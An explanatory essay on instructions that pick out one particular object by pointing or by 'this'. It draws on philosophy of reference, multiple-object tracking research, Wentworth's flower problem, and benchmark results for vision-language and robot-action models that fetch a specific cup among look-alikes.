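# Goals set by pointing at an object, and how agents lose the object that was meant

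## What it means to set a goal by pointing

To set a goal by pointing is to give an agent (a person, a robot or a program) a task about one particular object, and to pick out that object with a gesture or a word like "this" instead of a description. A taxi passenger does this by pointing at a car and telling the driver "follow that car". Or suppose three white cups from the same box stand on a kitchen counter, and a woman points at the middle one and tells her robot "fetch this cup". The middle cup is the *referent* of her instruction, the particular object the instruction is about. The other two are *distractors*, objects that resemble the referent and that the agent could mistake for it. The robot succeeds only if it brings back the middle cup, and nobody can tell from the cup's appearance whether it did.

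### Kinds and individuals

When a thirsty woman tells a robot "Fetch a cup," she sets a goal about a kind of object. Any cup will do, including a perfect duplicate of one on the counter. If she points at the middle cup and says "Fetch this cup" because her late father drank from it, she sets a goal about an individual object. A factory could copy that cup down to the last scratch in the glaze, but the copy would still not be the one her father drank from. A camera could not detect this difference because it lies in the cups' history.

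*Philosophical Investigations* (Wittgenstein, 1953) describes a toy language in which a builder gives an assistant both sorts of order. In the first, the builder calls out a number, "slab" and "there", and holds up a colour sample. The assistant takes that many slabs of that colour from the stock, and it doesn't matter which ones. In the second, the builder says only "this" and "there", pointing first at a stone and then at a place, so only that stone will do.

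The same book has a case about what happens when the object is gone. The builder's tools carry marks that serve as their names. One tool breaks, and the builder, who doesn't know this, calls for it by name. What should the assistant do? Wittgenstein's reply is that nobody has settled it. The assistant might stand there at a loss, or hold up the pieces, or the two of them might have agreed beforehand on a shake of the head. If the builder had asked for any hammer, the assistant would simply fetch another one. An agent with an individual goal needs something like that shake of the head, because otherwise the nearest substitute is the only thing it can deliver. (How much change a cup can go through and still be the same cup is a separate question.)

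### What a pointing gesture leaves open

Philosophers have long doubted that pointing alone can establish which thing a person means. In *The Blue Book*, Wittgenstein imagines someone explaining the made-up word "tove" by pointing at a pencil and saying "this is tove". The listener could take the word to mean "pencil", "round", "wood", "one" or "hard". His example is a definition, but orders given by pointing are ambiguous in the same way. A finger that points at the middle cup also points at its handle, the coffee inside it and the row of cups. Pointing may not even pick out a particular object. A customer who points at a display cup and says "I'll take that one" will be happy with a boxed copy from the stockroom.

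W. V. Quine pushed the doubt further by imagining a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears, and translates it as "rabbit". But an undetached part of a rabbit and a momentary slice of a rabbit's life are also present each time. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2007) presents Quine's argument that these schemes of translation sort true sentences from false ones about equally well, so there is no fact of the matter about which is right. Other philosophers have offered counterexamples, and the dispute has run for decades.

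For someone building a robot, the ambiguity between an object and its parts matters less than it first seems, because a robot that fetches the handle of an unbroken cup also fetches the cup. It can still cause trouble when the parts separate. If a passenger says "follow that lorry" while pointing at the trailer, the instruction becomes ambiguous when the cab unhitches and drives off. The ambiguity between an object and its time slices matters too, because an agent whose target is the car exactly as it looks at this instant has no target a second later.

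Wittgenstein thought that whether someone pointed to the shape or to the colour depends on what happened before and after the pointing, and that we find out how a listener understood a definition by watching how the listener uses it. People who have fetched each other cups all their lives already share a great deal of background, so the gesture only has to supply what is missing. A robot has to get that background from its training.

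### Demonstratives, names and keeping track

The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished pure indexicals, such as "I" and "today", from true demonstratives, such as "this" and "that". A pure indexical's meaning and context automatically settle what it refers to. A true demonstrative also requires something from the speaker, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals* describes as a gesture or a special intention. Usually the gesture and the intention pick out the same object. But suppose the woman points over her shoulder to where she left her cup, not knowing that her son has moved it and put his own there. She is pointing at her son's cup but means her own, so a robot that relies only on the gesture will bring the wrong one.

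Neither the gesture nor the intention requires an accurate description. The woman may believe her enamel cup is porcelain, and "this cup" still gets her the cup. Saul Kripke made the same point about names in *Naming and Necessity*. As Kamp (2022) summarises his account in *The Links of Causal Chains*, people introduce a name as a label for some entity, in a kind of baptism, and the name then spreads from speaker to speaker. Holton (2005) adds that each person who learns the name must intend to use it for whoever their teacher used it for. Kripke's example is a man who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman but would have trouble telling him from Murray Gell-Mann. When that man says "Feynman", he still refers to Feynman. Devitt (2021), in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, considers this appeal to speakers' ignorance and error Kripke's most powerful argument against the rival theory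 that a name refers to whatever fits a description in the speaker's mind.

The rival theory may be wrong about names, but it is easy to build into a machine. Suppose the kitchen robot labels the middle cup C2 and hands the job to a second robot. If the second robot uses "C2" for whatever the first one used it for, the label still leads back to the middle cup. If it instead looks up a stored description, "white cup, plain rim", and takes the best match on the counter, the chain is broken and three cups fit. A goal about one particular cup has become a goal about a kind of cup, though the label in the log hasn't changed. The causal account places the referent at the start of the chain, but it doesn't guarantee that the label will keep leading there, since a chain can break or shift to a new object along the way.

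Names let us think about objects that are elsewhere. Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), gave a detailed account of demonstrative thinking, which is about an object in front of the thinker. McDowell (1998), in *Evans, Gareth (1946–80)*, writes that such thinking exploits the thinker's ability to perceive the object. When a passenger watches another car, information flows from the car to the passenger. While it does, the passenger can go on thinking "it's slowing down, now it's turning" about the same car. Keeping track of the car is a skill, and it can fail without any signal. If the passenger's eyes drift to a car in the next lane, "it's turning" is now about that car.

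Philosophers disagree about how much the information link has to provide. John Campbell devised a case in which an angled mirror makes a tomato seem to be somewhere it isn't. He used it against Evans, whom he read as requiring that the link let the thinker locate the object directly. Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, thinks this misreads Evans. A similar error occurs in practice when someone knocks a robot's camera out of alignment. The robot may have a good link to the right cup and still reach for a bare patch of counter.

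### Visual indexes and object files

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human vision needs something very like the word "this". In *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision* (2001), he argues that a visual system cannot pick things out by description alone, because any number of things may fit a description, and an individual can change any of its visible properties and remain the same individual. When someone notices a new property of an object in a scene, they also have to add it to the record of that very object. Searching the old records for a matching description may fail, because the records are sketchy and the object may have changed. Pylyshyn proposed that early vision has a pool of four or five *visual indexes*. An index works like a pointer in a computer. It sticks to an object and gives access to it without encoding what the object is like.

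Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, had tested the idea on seven students. Ten identical plus signs appeared on a screen, and between one and five of them flashed to show that they were targets. Then all ten moved about at random for 7 to 15 seconds while the students kept their eyes on a central square. When one of the signs briefly turned into a solid square, the students had to press a key if and only if it was a target. With five targets, they still got 85.6% right. As with the father's cup, the targets differed from the others only in their history, so the students could identify them only by each sign's continuous path since the flash, not from the current display or a memory of an earlier one.

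In a second study, Pylyshyn and Storm considered whether people could be checking the targets one by one and updating a remembered position for each. They calculated that this strategy would give no more than about 40% accuracy, and people scored 87%. The program always kept the signs at least 0.75 degrees of visual angle apart so that their paths would stay unambiguous. The results therefore show that people can follow several continuous paths at once, but not what people do when the paths run into each other.

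The limit of "about four" objects has not held up as a fixed number. In *How many objects can you track?*, Alvarez and Franconeri (2007) had people set the top speed at which they could follow between one and eight of sixteen moving circles. People could follow up to eight at slow speeds but only one at some high speeds, and going from one target to two cut the top speed by 30%. These results fit a shared resource that people spread across targets better than four or five separate pointers. *Tracking Multiple Objects Is Limited Only by Object Spacing* attributes the whole limit to crowding, because large changes in speed and tracking time made no difference when the experimenters kept the spacing between objects constant. The details of Pylyshyn's mechanism are therefore in some doubt, but the taxi driver still faces the task he set people, which is to follow an individual when appearance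 is no help.

*Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* reports that people who had successfully tracked a set of targets knew that an object belonged to the set but were poor at recalling which target it was.

An index holds no information about its object, so that information has to be stored elsewhere. Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed in 1992 that the visual system opens an *object file* for each thing it sees, a temporary record of its features and where it has been. In one of their experiments, a letter appeared briefly inside a box, and the box then moved. The letter's priming effect, its influence on how people responded to a later letter, moved with the box instead of staying at the old location. Kahneman and colleagues suggested that an index might be the first stage of such a file, before any features are recorded. According to *Prediction processes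 during multiple object tracking (MOT)*, when a moving object passes briefly out of sight, people can find it again using either its surface features or its position and motion, depending on which information is available and reliable. Pylyshyn's index lapses once the object is out of view, as "this" does and a name does not, so an agent that has to find its cup again tomorrow needs something more durable.

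### Bind, maintain, act

The agent must first *bind* the goal to an object by working out which one the instruction means. It must then *maintain* that link while the object moves, changes and disappears behind things, and finally *act* on that object and leave the others alone. The link inside the agent between the goal and one particular object is called the *binding*. Acting also requires this link because, as Pylyshyn points out, nobody can command an arm to reach for "something that is red", "only to reach for a particular individual object".

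Engineers use different programs for different parts of this. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images or video together with text, and answers in text or coordinates. Given a photograph of the counter and the words "the middle cup", it can return the corners of a box around that cup. Connecting words or a gesture to an object or region is called *grounding*, and it belongs to the bind step. A *tracker* follows a designated object from one video frame to the next. Once a person or another program draws a box around the car in the first frame, the tracker outputs a box for every later frame, without needing any words. If the car disappears for a while, or a different camera takes over, the system also needs *re-identification*, the ability to recognise that an object in view now is the same individual as one seen earlier.

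A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. If a single network does all of this, there may be no separate record of which cup the robot is targeting, and an engineer who wants to check the target may have little evidence except where the arm moves.

The binding can go wrong in four ways. *Misbinding* happens at the start, when the agent attaches its goal to the wrong object. The robot stands off to one side of the woman, misjudges the line of her finger from there and binds to the left-hand cup. From then on it may do everything flawlessly, and it delivers the wrong cup without a single tracking error. (A training label can misfire in a similar way, by attaching to the wrong cause of what a camera recorded.)

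*Drift* is slower. A tracker following a silver car at dusk updates its stored picture of the car every frame because the light is changing. A silver van pulls alongside and overlaps the edge of the tracker's bounding box. Each update includes slightly more of the van. By the time the vehicles separate, the stored picture mostly shows the van, so the box follows the van. An engineer who steps through the video may not find any single frame where the mistake happened.

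In a *swap*, another object takes the referent's place, either in the world or in the agent's records, and the agent pursues the goal with that object instead. For example, the car a taxi driver is following enters a tunnel, a second car of the same model comes out first, and the driver follows that one. The binding changes at a definite moment, even if nobody notices.

All of these can happen without anyone intending them, but a *spoof* is deliberate. Somebody makes one thing look like the referent, either to the agent's sensors or to the people overseeing the agent. For example, the driver of the silver car has a friend with the same model, who fits copied number plates and a matching roof rack and turns off at the next junction. The result is a misbinding if the fake is there when the passenger first points, and a swap if it turns up later. An operator watching the camera feed sees the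 right plates on the right model of car and has no reason to step in.

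## Deciding what counts as the same object

To judge whether a robot has lost the cup it was told to fetch, we need to know what counts as the same cup. Usually this is obvious. But suppose the middle cup's handle snaps off while the robot is crossing the kitchen, and the woman's son glues on a new one. Is the repaired cup still the one she told the robot to fetch? A better camera wouldn't help, because the answer depends on what her instruction covers.

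*Persistence conditions* are the rules that determine which changes an object survives and which result in what *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) calls "a numerically different entity". They are easy to confuse with methods for telling whether an object is the same one as before. *Identical Quantum Particles as Potential Parts* (2026) distinguishes persistence from reidentification, both for particles and for everyday solid objects. A cup in the dishwasher persists even if the robot can't tell which cup it is.

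### The flower problem

In *Pointing to a Flower* (2020), the AI alignment theorist John Wentworth puts the problem in a form that a programmer could, at least in principle, work on. He imagines a molecule-level simulation of a garden, in which a user starts by drawing a boundary around one flower. From then on, the code must be able to draw a box around that flower, render it without the background, and list the particles inside it. Meanwhile the flower moves, grows, blooms, wilts and exchanges most of its molecules with its surroundings, and similar flowers may stand nearby. If the flower dies and rots away, the code may return an error.

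Wentworth goes through six obvious definitions and finds a counterexample to each.

| What "this flower" could mean | Why it fails |
| --- | --- |
| The molecules inside the boundary at the start | Most of a flower's molecules turn over |
| Whatever is inside the original boundary now | The flower might move |
| Whatever looks like the original contents of the boundary | The flower blooms or wilts, and other flowers may look the same |
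| An instance of a recurring pattern, which a clustering program finds in the data | There may be no other flowers, and people can recognise a strange object unlike anything they have seen |
| The dense region that connects, through space and time, to the original one | Someone can dunk the flower in a bucket of water |
| The cells with roughly the original DNA, plus anything within a few microns of them | Expansion microscopy, which swells a specimen to show its details, can burst the cells and still leave the same flower. The rule also fails for clones and lifeless objects |

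The first definition would work for a cup over a single afternoon, because the cup keeps nearly all its molecules in that time, but no household robot could check them.

### Drawing the boundary by information

Wentworth's own proposal begins by splitting the simulation's variables into three groups. X contains everything inside a candidate boundary, Y contains everything far away, and Z contains the noisy material in between, such as the air. The noise in Z wipes out most of the detail about X before it can reach Y. What gets through is a summary of X, written f(X). The summary has to be complete, in the sense that someone who knows f(X) would learn nothing more about Y from the rest of X:

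P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

The summary has to include the flower's outer shape, because it affects air currents, raindrops and the image on an observer's retina. It can leave out the exact arrangement of the flower's cells, because that makes almost no difference to anything on the other side of the garden.

The boundary extends through time as well as space, and the user's drawing fixes only where it starts. From there, it could follow the flower as it moves, or it could stay put and soon contain only air. If it stays put, the flower's cells end up far outside it and so belong to Y. Because the cells mostly keep their positions relative to each other, their arrangement at the start is an excellent guide to their arrangement later, and f(X) has to include all of that detail. If the outer shape takes a thousand bits to describe and the cells take a billion, the boundary that follows the flower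 needs a summary of about a thousand bits, while the one that stays behind needs about a billion. Wentworth claims that the true flower's boundary is a local minimum, meaning that shifting it away from the flower makes the necessary summary larger.

Identifying the flower by its internal structure handles the counterexamples. Molecules can come and go because the information lies in their arrangement. A second flower may look identical from outside, but its veins run differently. Water hides fine detail at least as well as air does, and expansion microscopy enlarges the internal structure without scrambling it. Once the flower has rotted, its structure is gone and the boundary can end. The user only has to believe that the flower's veins are laid out today much as they were yesterday, without knowing what the layout is.

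In a cup, the grain of the fired clay corresponds to the veins. It will differ between the three cups even when no photograph shows it, so the criterion distinguishes them. In the comments under the post, Wentworth accepts that a ship rebuilt perfectly, down to the molecules, would unambiguously be the same ship, since all the information carries over. But the woman whose father drank from the middle cup might refuse a cup rebuilt that way for the same reason she would refuse a factory copy.

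### Difficulties and objections

The argument requires some uncertainty. If the world were perfectly deterministic and an observer knew every molecule in it, no part could give the observer new information about another. Wentworth responds by bringing in causation, so the summary must also contain whatever is needed to predict how distant things would respond if someone intervened on the flower or on those things. He expects chaos to make small interventions behave like noise, and admits that this is hand-wavy. The problem is minor for robotics because no robot will ever know every molecule in its kitchen.

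Oddly shaped boundaries are more of a problem, because a boundary could extend outwards to enclose every particle that touches the flower and so let even less information out. Wentworth would penalise such shapes by adding the boundary's complexity to the score. The size of the penalty depends on the language used to describe shapes, which he leaves open.

One commenter pointed out that a petal is an object too. Wentworth agrees, and expects the petal's boundary to be another local minimum. The user's initial drawing selects the whole flower rather than a petal. The drawing can be a little careless because the code can adjust it to the nearest minimum, but if someone draws a careless line around a cup on a saucer, the code might adjust it to enclose both.

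The same commenter noted that people can point to "this cubic metre of air". Five minutes later, that could mean the same region of the room, the same molecules, or wherever the draught has taken that region. No structure holds the air together, so under Wentworth's criterion there is no object to follow, and he thinks that is correct. Other things people point to, such as the seat of a one-piece plastic chair, aren't independent objects either, but they are easier to handle because the code can track the chair and locate the seat relative to it.

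Another commenter doubted the whole approach, arguing that people recognise objects as instances of recurring patterns and can combine patterns they already know, which is how someone could identify a rubber wine glass at first sight. If so, a method that works on a completely different principle should either disagree with people often or use their patterns implicitly. Wentworth replied that the two accounts are closer than they look. People don't see a flower's cells, so their confidence that its insides stay much the same must come from noticing patterns and inferring a hidden cause, which is the stable structure. The commenter found this reasonable for physical objects but noted that "grammar" and "running" name patterns with no such structure behind them.

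For the cup, both seem necessary. A robot can learn from recurring patterns that cups survive hot water and break under a hammer, but not which of three matching cups the woman meant.

An object's boundary may also depend on whose purposes it serves. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a later critique of Wentworth's wider programme, describes two agents playing a game on a grid of 36 black and white pixels. They have the same view and memory limits, but one scores points by treating the top and bottom halves differently and the other by treating the rim and the middle differently, so they would probably divide the grid in different ways. A commenter on the post argues that any environment still contains a discrete set of natural abstractions, of which narrower agents use only some. Even if that is right, a robot can't determine from a set of candidate boundaries alone which of them its user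 cares about.

### What later work has made precise

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved results about one ingredient of the proposal, the information that connects two parts of the world. Let X₁ be the cup now and X₂ the cup in an hour. A hidden variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. And either one alone is enough to work out Λ, with at most a small uncertainty ε left over:

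H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Suppose two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has hidden variables that explain the connection between them. If the first agent's variable is a natural latent, the theorem guarantees that it is approximately a function of the second agent's variables, however differently the second agent thinks. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is a system in which part of the state is conserved over some period while the rest gets scrambled. The conserved part is then an approximate natural latent between the earlier and later states. In the cup, the grain of the clay is conserved while the swirl of the coffee is not. Such a latent gives a robot and its owner something in common to refer to. However, the theorem assumes that the agents already agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, so it doesn't determine where to draw the cup's boundary.

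Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, come from a separate tradition and have an algorithm that does find boundaries. They look for a *Markov blanket*, a set of boundary variables b that screens off the inside z from the outside s:

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) p(z | b)

The algorithm labels each small element of a system, at each moment, as object, boundary or environment. Labels can change, but an element can't go straight from object to environment. Beck and Ramstead trained it on 200 simulated flames burning along a fuse, giving it only the fuel, oxidiser and temperature at each point. In the most common solution, the object label travelled with the flame even though the burning material kept changing, and it vanished when the flame went out. Wentworth had suggested a wave as an easy first test of his idea because, much like a flame,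 a wave moves while the particles that make it up change.

The fuse result is encouraging but falls some way short of following one flower. Nearly every patch of a system has a blanket, so Beck and Ramstead need an extra rule that favours the simplest overall dynamics. Some runs still labelled the burnt stretch of fuse as the object, though these scored worse. Their definition also picks out types. Two flames whose boundaries have the same statistics are the same type of thing, and the definition has no further criterion for singling out one particular flame. When the data stop, the labels in this version soon decay to a uniform guess, which would be a serious handicap whenever the object is hidden from view.

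### Rules for labelling broken objects

People who label video for training trackers have to decide what counts as the same object without a settled theory. They need difficult examples because, as *Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations* (2025) explains, trackers such as SAM 2 often fail when an object transforms. Its old appearance is no longer a guide, and the trackers assume that the target stays in one connected piece. To label a video of a breaking egg, someone has to decide what counts as the egg afterwards, and the makers of different datasets have made different choices.

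In *Breaking the "Object" in Video Object Segmentation*, Tokmakov, Li and Gaidon (2022) labelled 713 videos on the principle that every part of an object keeps the original object's identity, so the yolk of a broken egg is still labelled as the egg. Where the whites of several eggs had run together, the labellers marked the region "Ignore", which excludes it from training and scoring. In *Taking Apart and Putting Together*, Gardenal, Liu and colleagues (2026) used nearly the opposite rule for their 50 videos, in which any assembly or disassembly ends the identities of the objects involved and starts new ones.

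Lam, Sun and Hariharan (2026), in *Tracking Objects Through Assembly and Decomposition*, took their definition of a transformation from cognitive science, where an object is something whose points form a connected surface at all times. They end a designated object's track when it merges into a larger object. If something else merges into the designated object, the track continues and includes the addition. They had to leave out 20 videos from an older dataset whose makers kept labelling a puzzle piece after someone fitted it into the puzzle.

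So a tracker that keeps one label on both halves of a broken cup is right by Tokmakov and colleagues' rule and wrong by Gardenal and colleagues'. None of these rules is a mistake, since labellers can apply each one consistently, but they can be poor guides to what a person wants. By Gardenal and colleagues' rule, a travel mug stops being the same object when its lid is screwed on, but someone who said "fetch this mug" a minute earlier would still consider it the same mug.

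### A procedure for the cup

The word "cup" doesn't specify which changes a cup can undergo and still be the same cup. *Referential Regimes* (2026) makes this point about records: copying a report preserves its content but creates another token, so whether the record has survived depends on whether the content or the token matters. A designer can list the changes likely to happen to the cup and decide, before the robot sets off, which ones would make it a different cup.

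Most changes are easy to judge. The cup is still the same cup after being washed, moved, filled, put away or chipped, and the goal shouldn't change even if the cup looks different. Shattering ends the cup, at least for anyone who wants to drink from it. Wentworth's criterion is awkward to apply here because the shards keep their grain almost intact, so most of the information survives, whereas a rotting flower loses its fine structure. The cup has lost its shape and use, so the designer has to add a separate condition that it keep them. The woman may still want the shards of her father's cup, so the robot should ask before sweeping them up.

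The replaced handle raises the same question as the old dispute over the ship of Theseus. According to Plutarch, the Athenians preserved the ship by replacing its timbers as they rotted. Thomas Hobbes added a second ship, built from the discarded timbers, which makes it unclear which one is the ship of Theseus. A commenter on *Pointing to a Flower* took the information criterion to imply that the ship remains the same under gradual repair. Wentworth says that with a second ship built from the old parts, more than one boundary is a local minimum that fits the starting point, and the choice depends on which distant facts matter to the person asking.

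It is reasonable for the robot to treat the cup with a new handle as the same cup. Someone who wants coffee will accept it, and a daughter who cares about the rim her father drank from probably will too. A museum that wants only original parts may not. If the son has also glued the old handle onto another cup, the cup with the original body is the better candidate, since it has most of the original material and still holds coffee. If he later replaces the body as well, the robot has no good default and should ask.

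Another commenter wanted the program to answer "N/A" in such cases, rather than yes or no. Wentworth's reply was that an algorithm can be correct and still return an ambiguous answer, as long as it does so in the cases that people also find ambiguous. In practice the robot needs three separate reports:

- It can't find the cup. The cup may be in a cupboard, and the goal stands.
- It has found something that may or may not still count as the cup, such as a body with a new handle. The user decides.
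- No referent is left. The cup has gone through a change that ends it, and there is nothing to fetch.

To report that the woman's cup no longer exists, the robot needs evidence that it was destroyed, and an empty space on the counter isn't enough. If the robot saw her cup, the middle one, fall and break, it should say so and leave the other two where they are. If it comes back from charging to find two intact cups and a heap of shards, it knows that one of the three broke. Unless it can tell which one, it can't yet report that hers is gone, and it shouldn't bring her either of the intact cups as hers.

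## Working out which object is meant

A robot can have exactly the right criteria for whether a cup is still the same cup after a change, yet start with the wrong cup. The chance of this kind of misbinding depends partly on how the person specifies the target.

### Ways to specify a target

| What the person provides | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- |
| A description ("the white cup") | Every object that fits, which here means all three cups |
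| A spatial relation ("the cup on the left") | Whose left, and what happens if someone moves the cups before the robot looks |
| A pointing gesture | Where the line of the finger ends, and which object along it the person means |
| A click on the camera image | Whether the target is the cup, its handle or the saucer underneath |
| A box drawn on the image | Which object inside the rectangle is the target, if two cups overlap |
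| A mask, which marks the object's exact pixels | Very little in this image, though it covers only the side of the cup facing the camera |
| Photos of the object taken earlier | Which of several objects that look like the photos is the one in them |

A click, a box or a mask only works if the target is already in view, whereas words can send a robot to a cup in another room. *USS* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared clicks, boxes, masks and verbal descriptions. A walking robot was trained in simulation to follow a person, with a separate version for each method, and then tested in 20 real-world trials per method in each of four settings. The robot received one prompt at the start and no corrections. In an empty corridor, every method worked every time. When two people looked alike, the robot succeeded in 90% of trials with a box, 80% with a click, 70% with a mask and 45% with a description.

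Both people wore black tops, but their trousers differed and the description was enough to identify the right person, so the robot failed to match the description to that person. A trial also counted as a failure if the robot switched people later, so these figures combine misbinding with swaps. The mask may have done worse than the box because the design feeds masks into the network by a different route, and the gap is only four trials.

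Spatial words can fail in the same way. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) put three grocery items in a row and gave a robot arm instructions like "place the left object in the bin". The best of four standard VLAs succeeded less than 35% of the time, about the same as picking at random.

### From an expression to a point, box or mask

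A *referring expression* is a phrase that picks out an object in an image, such as "the cup nearest the kettle". A VLM divides the image into small patches, turns each into a vector (a list of numbers), and processes these vectors together with the words. It then has to output the object's location.

Many models output the object's location as coordinates. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a vocabulary of 1,000 coordinate symbols, which it combines into points and boxes. If the image contains no object of the kind the user asked for, the model can output "None".

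Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoPoint*, had their model choose among the patches instead. The model produces a query vector q from the words and image so far, and compares it with a key vector kᵢ for each patch i:

score(i) = kᵢ · q / √M

Here M, the length of the vectors, is 512. The model picks the highest-scoring patch, an area of 28 by 28 pixels, then one quarter of that patch, then one of nine positions within that quarter. This gives a point accurate to about 5 pixels. In this basic form, the model has to choose a patch even when none of them scores well, and it sometimes produced far too many points. Clark and colleagues therefore added a "no more points" option that the model can choose instead of a patch.

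A point can be enough for a robot to act on. According to *PointRL* (2026), a point can serve as a click, a target for a robot's gripper, or a prompt for a segmentation model, which returns the mask of the object at that point.

### How often models choose correctly

On RefCOCOg, a standard collection of photographs with descriptions of objects in them, Yu and colleagues counted a point as correct if it landed on the object. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 87.8% and their own much smaller model 90.4%. When scored on boxes instead of points, GPT-6 Astra got only 75.0%, but that measure also penalises boxes that fit badly, so it probably finds the right object more often than that score suggests. On RefSpatial, a test of spatial instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 85.9% and the smaller model 69.0%. There is more room to improve on PointBench, another pointing test, where Clark and colleagues report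 70.7% for their model and 89.1% for people.

High scores on the RefCOCO family of tests are weak evidence that a model can pick out the right cup from three similar ones on a counter. Many of the photographs contain so few objects similar to the target that a model barely needs to read the expression describing it. In *Ref-Adv*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) scrambled the word order of the expressions in RefCOCO. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large model, still found the target 82.8% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the original wording. When they replaced every expression with "the one", the model found the target 35.1% of the time.

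Dong and colleagues then built a harder test in which every image has at least three objects of the target's kind, including one that fits part of the expression but not all of it. They kept an item only if three people agreed that the expression was correct and unambiguous. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell to 58.3%. On a public subset of the test, it scored 57.0% with two or three distractors and 41.1% with seven or more. *RefBench-PRO* (2025) reports a similar pattern across several models, whose accuracy dropped by about 21% as the number of distractors grew and by about 26% as targets got smaller. Newer models may do better, but these results are a good reason to test a robot among objects that resemble its target.

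Models have trouble interpreting pointing fingers too. *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of simulated scenes and pictures from smart glasses in which the wearer points at something and asks a question about it, such as how to use "this". People answered 95.9% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.3% and GPT-5 mini 58.8%, while random guessing on the questions with fixed options would score about 30%.

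Li and colleagues sorted 400 wrong answers by cause. Most often, the model either chose an object right beside the finger in the picture or ignored the gesture and chose something eye-catching. In one example, the user points at a white jacket, but from the camera's angle the finger appears closer to a brown one, and both models they tried answered about the brown one. Saying "the object I am pointing at" instead of "this" didn't reliably help. Training on simulated scenes did help, because a simulator can trace the exact line from the fingertip to the object. It raised one small model's score on real pictures from 58.1% to 72.0%.

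### Personal objects: "Bring My Cup!"

If the woman says "bring my cup" without pointing, the robot can't identify her cup from the words or the scene. It can do so from photos of her cup, provided the cup looks different from the others. Lee, Mo and Han (2026), in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, used photos this way to adapt a VLA without retraining it. Their system changes only the pictures and the instruction the VLA receives.

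1. The user supplies about five photos of the cup. An image encoder turns each photo k into a vector z_k, with similar vectors for things that look alike.
2. The program extracts the word "cup" from the instruction, and a detector draws a box around every cup in view. The encoder turns the contents of each box i into a vector e_i.
3. Each photo votes for the box it resembles most, which is the one with the highest cosine similarity cos(e_i, z_k). The box with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties.
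4. A segmentation model turns the winning box into a mask, and a tracker carries the mask forward from frame to frame.
5. The program tints the masked pixels red and changes "my cup" to "the red cup".

Lee and colleagues tested their system on a real robot arm, placing each target beside two look-alikes of the same category. When the robot only had to select the target, the unmodified VLA succeeded in 30% of trials, about what random choice would give. Written descriptions of the object raised this to 40–45%, and the photo system reached 80%. When the robot also had to pick the object up and put it somewhere, the photo system raised success from 18.8% to 58.8%.

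The tint and the new wording work well only together. On one simulated arm, the full system succeeded 83.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% with the tint but the original words, and 18.8% with the new words but no tint. A VLA that has learned to pick up red things can follow "the red cup" if one cup looks red, but it has never learned that a tint shows which cup is "mine".

Lee and colleagues also broke down what went wrong. The last three columns show shares of the failed trials.

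| Setting | Trials that failed | Wrong instance highlighted | Cameras disagreed on the instance | Right instance, but the action failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated Google robot, one camera | 37.6% | 13.1% | n/a | 86.9% |
| Simulated WidowX arm, one camera | 16.6% | 21.4% | n/a | 78.6% |
| Simulated Franka arm, three cameras | 38.4% | n/a | 59.2% | 40.8% |
| Real SO-101 arm, three cameras | 31.9% | n/a | 50.9% | 49.1% |

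With one camera, the system highlighted the wrong object in only about 4% or 5% of all trials. Most failures came after it had found the right one, when the arm fumbled the grasp or the placement. (Policies can also ground an instruction correctly and still reach for something else.)

On the real robot, the cameras highlighted different objects in about 16% of all trials. Each camera runs its own vote, so the front camera may highlight the woman's cup while the wrist camera, which sees only part of the scene, highlights her son's. The VLA then receives images with two different cups highlighted in red. Using five photos doesn't prevent this, because their votes are counted separately for each camera. Lee and colleagues suggest choosing one object for all the cameras together, by adding up how well each camera's candidate matches the photos and how well the candidates match each other. They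 warn that this could make every camera highlight the wrong cup. Their breakdown has no category for that failure with three cameras, so it doesn't show whether the failure already happens.

The vote also cannot return "none of these". If the woman's cup is in the dishwasher and two others are on the counter, the vote will pick one of those two. The system skips the highlighting only when the detector finds no cups, and then it passes the plain picture to the VLA, which may grab something anyway.

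### When the named object is absent

Vo and colleagues measured how often vision-language-action models (VLAs) grab an object when the one they were asked for is missing. They put a single grocery item on a table, such as a ketchup bottle, and told the robot to put a different one, such as mustard, in the bin. The right response was to leave the ketchup alone. In an initial check with four objects and 20 attempts per pairing, three standard VLAs picked up the wrong object in most pairings, often more than 75% of the time. In the main test of 100 attempts per model, Pi-0.5 refrained about 40% of the time at best, and the other three models refrained between 10% and 15% of the time.

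The training explains much of this. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on 2,000 demonstrations, each with one object on the table and an instruction that named it. A robot can succeed every time in such data by picking up whatever is there, so the data doesn't teach it to use the instruction. The low figures therefore apply to VLAs trained this way. Such training is common because researchers rarely collect demonstrations of a robot correctly doing nothing.

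Vo and colleagues raised the rate of refraining to about 95% by separating the choice of object from the movement. A segmentation model outlines everything on the table and numbers each outline. A VLM then lists the numbers of the objects the instruction mentions. The program blanks out everything else and turns what remains into a depth image, so if the mustard isn't there, the VLA's input contains no bottle to pick up.

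This is still an easier problem than the missing cup. Ketchup and mustard are different kinds of thing, and a VLM can tell them apart by their labels. If the woman's cup is missing but her son's is there, his cup still fits the description. To refrain from acting on his cup, the system would need evidence about which individual cup it is, and a VLM that only checks for "cup" doesn't provide any.

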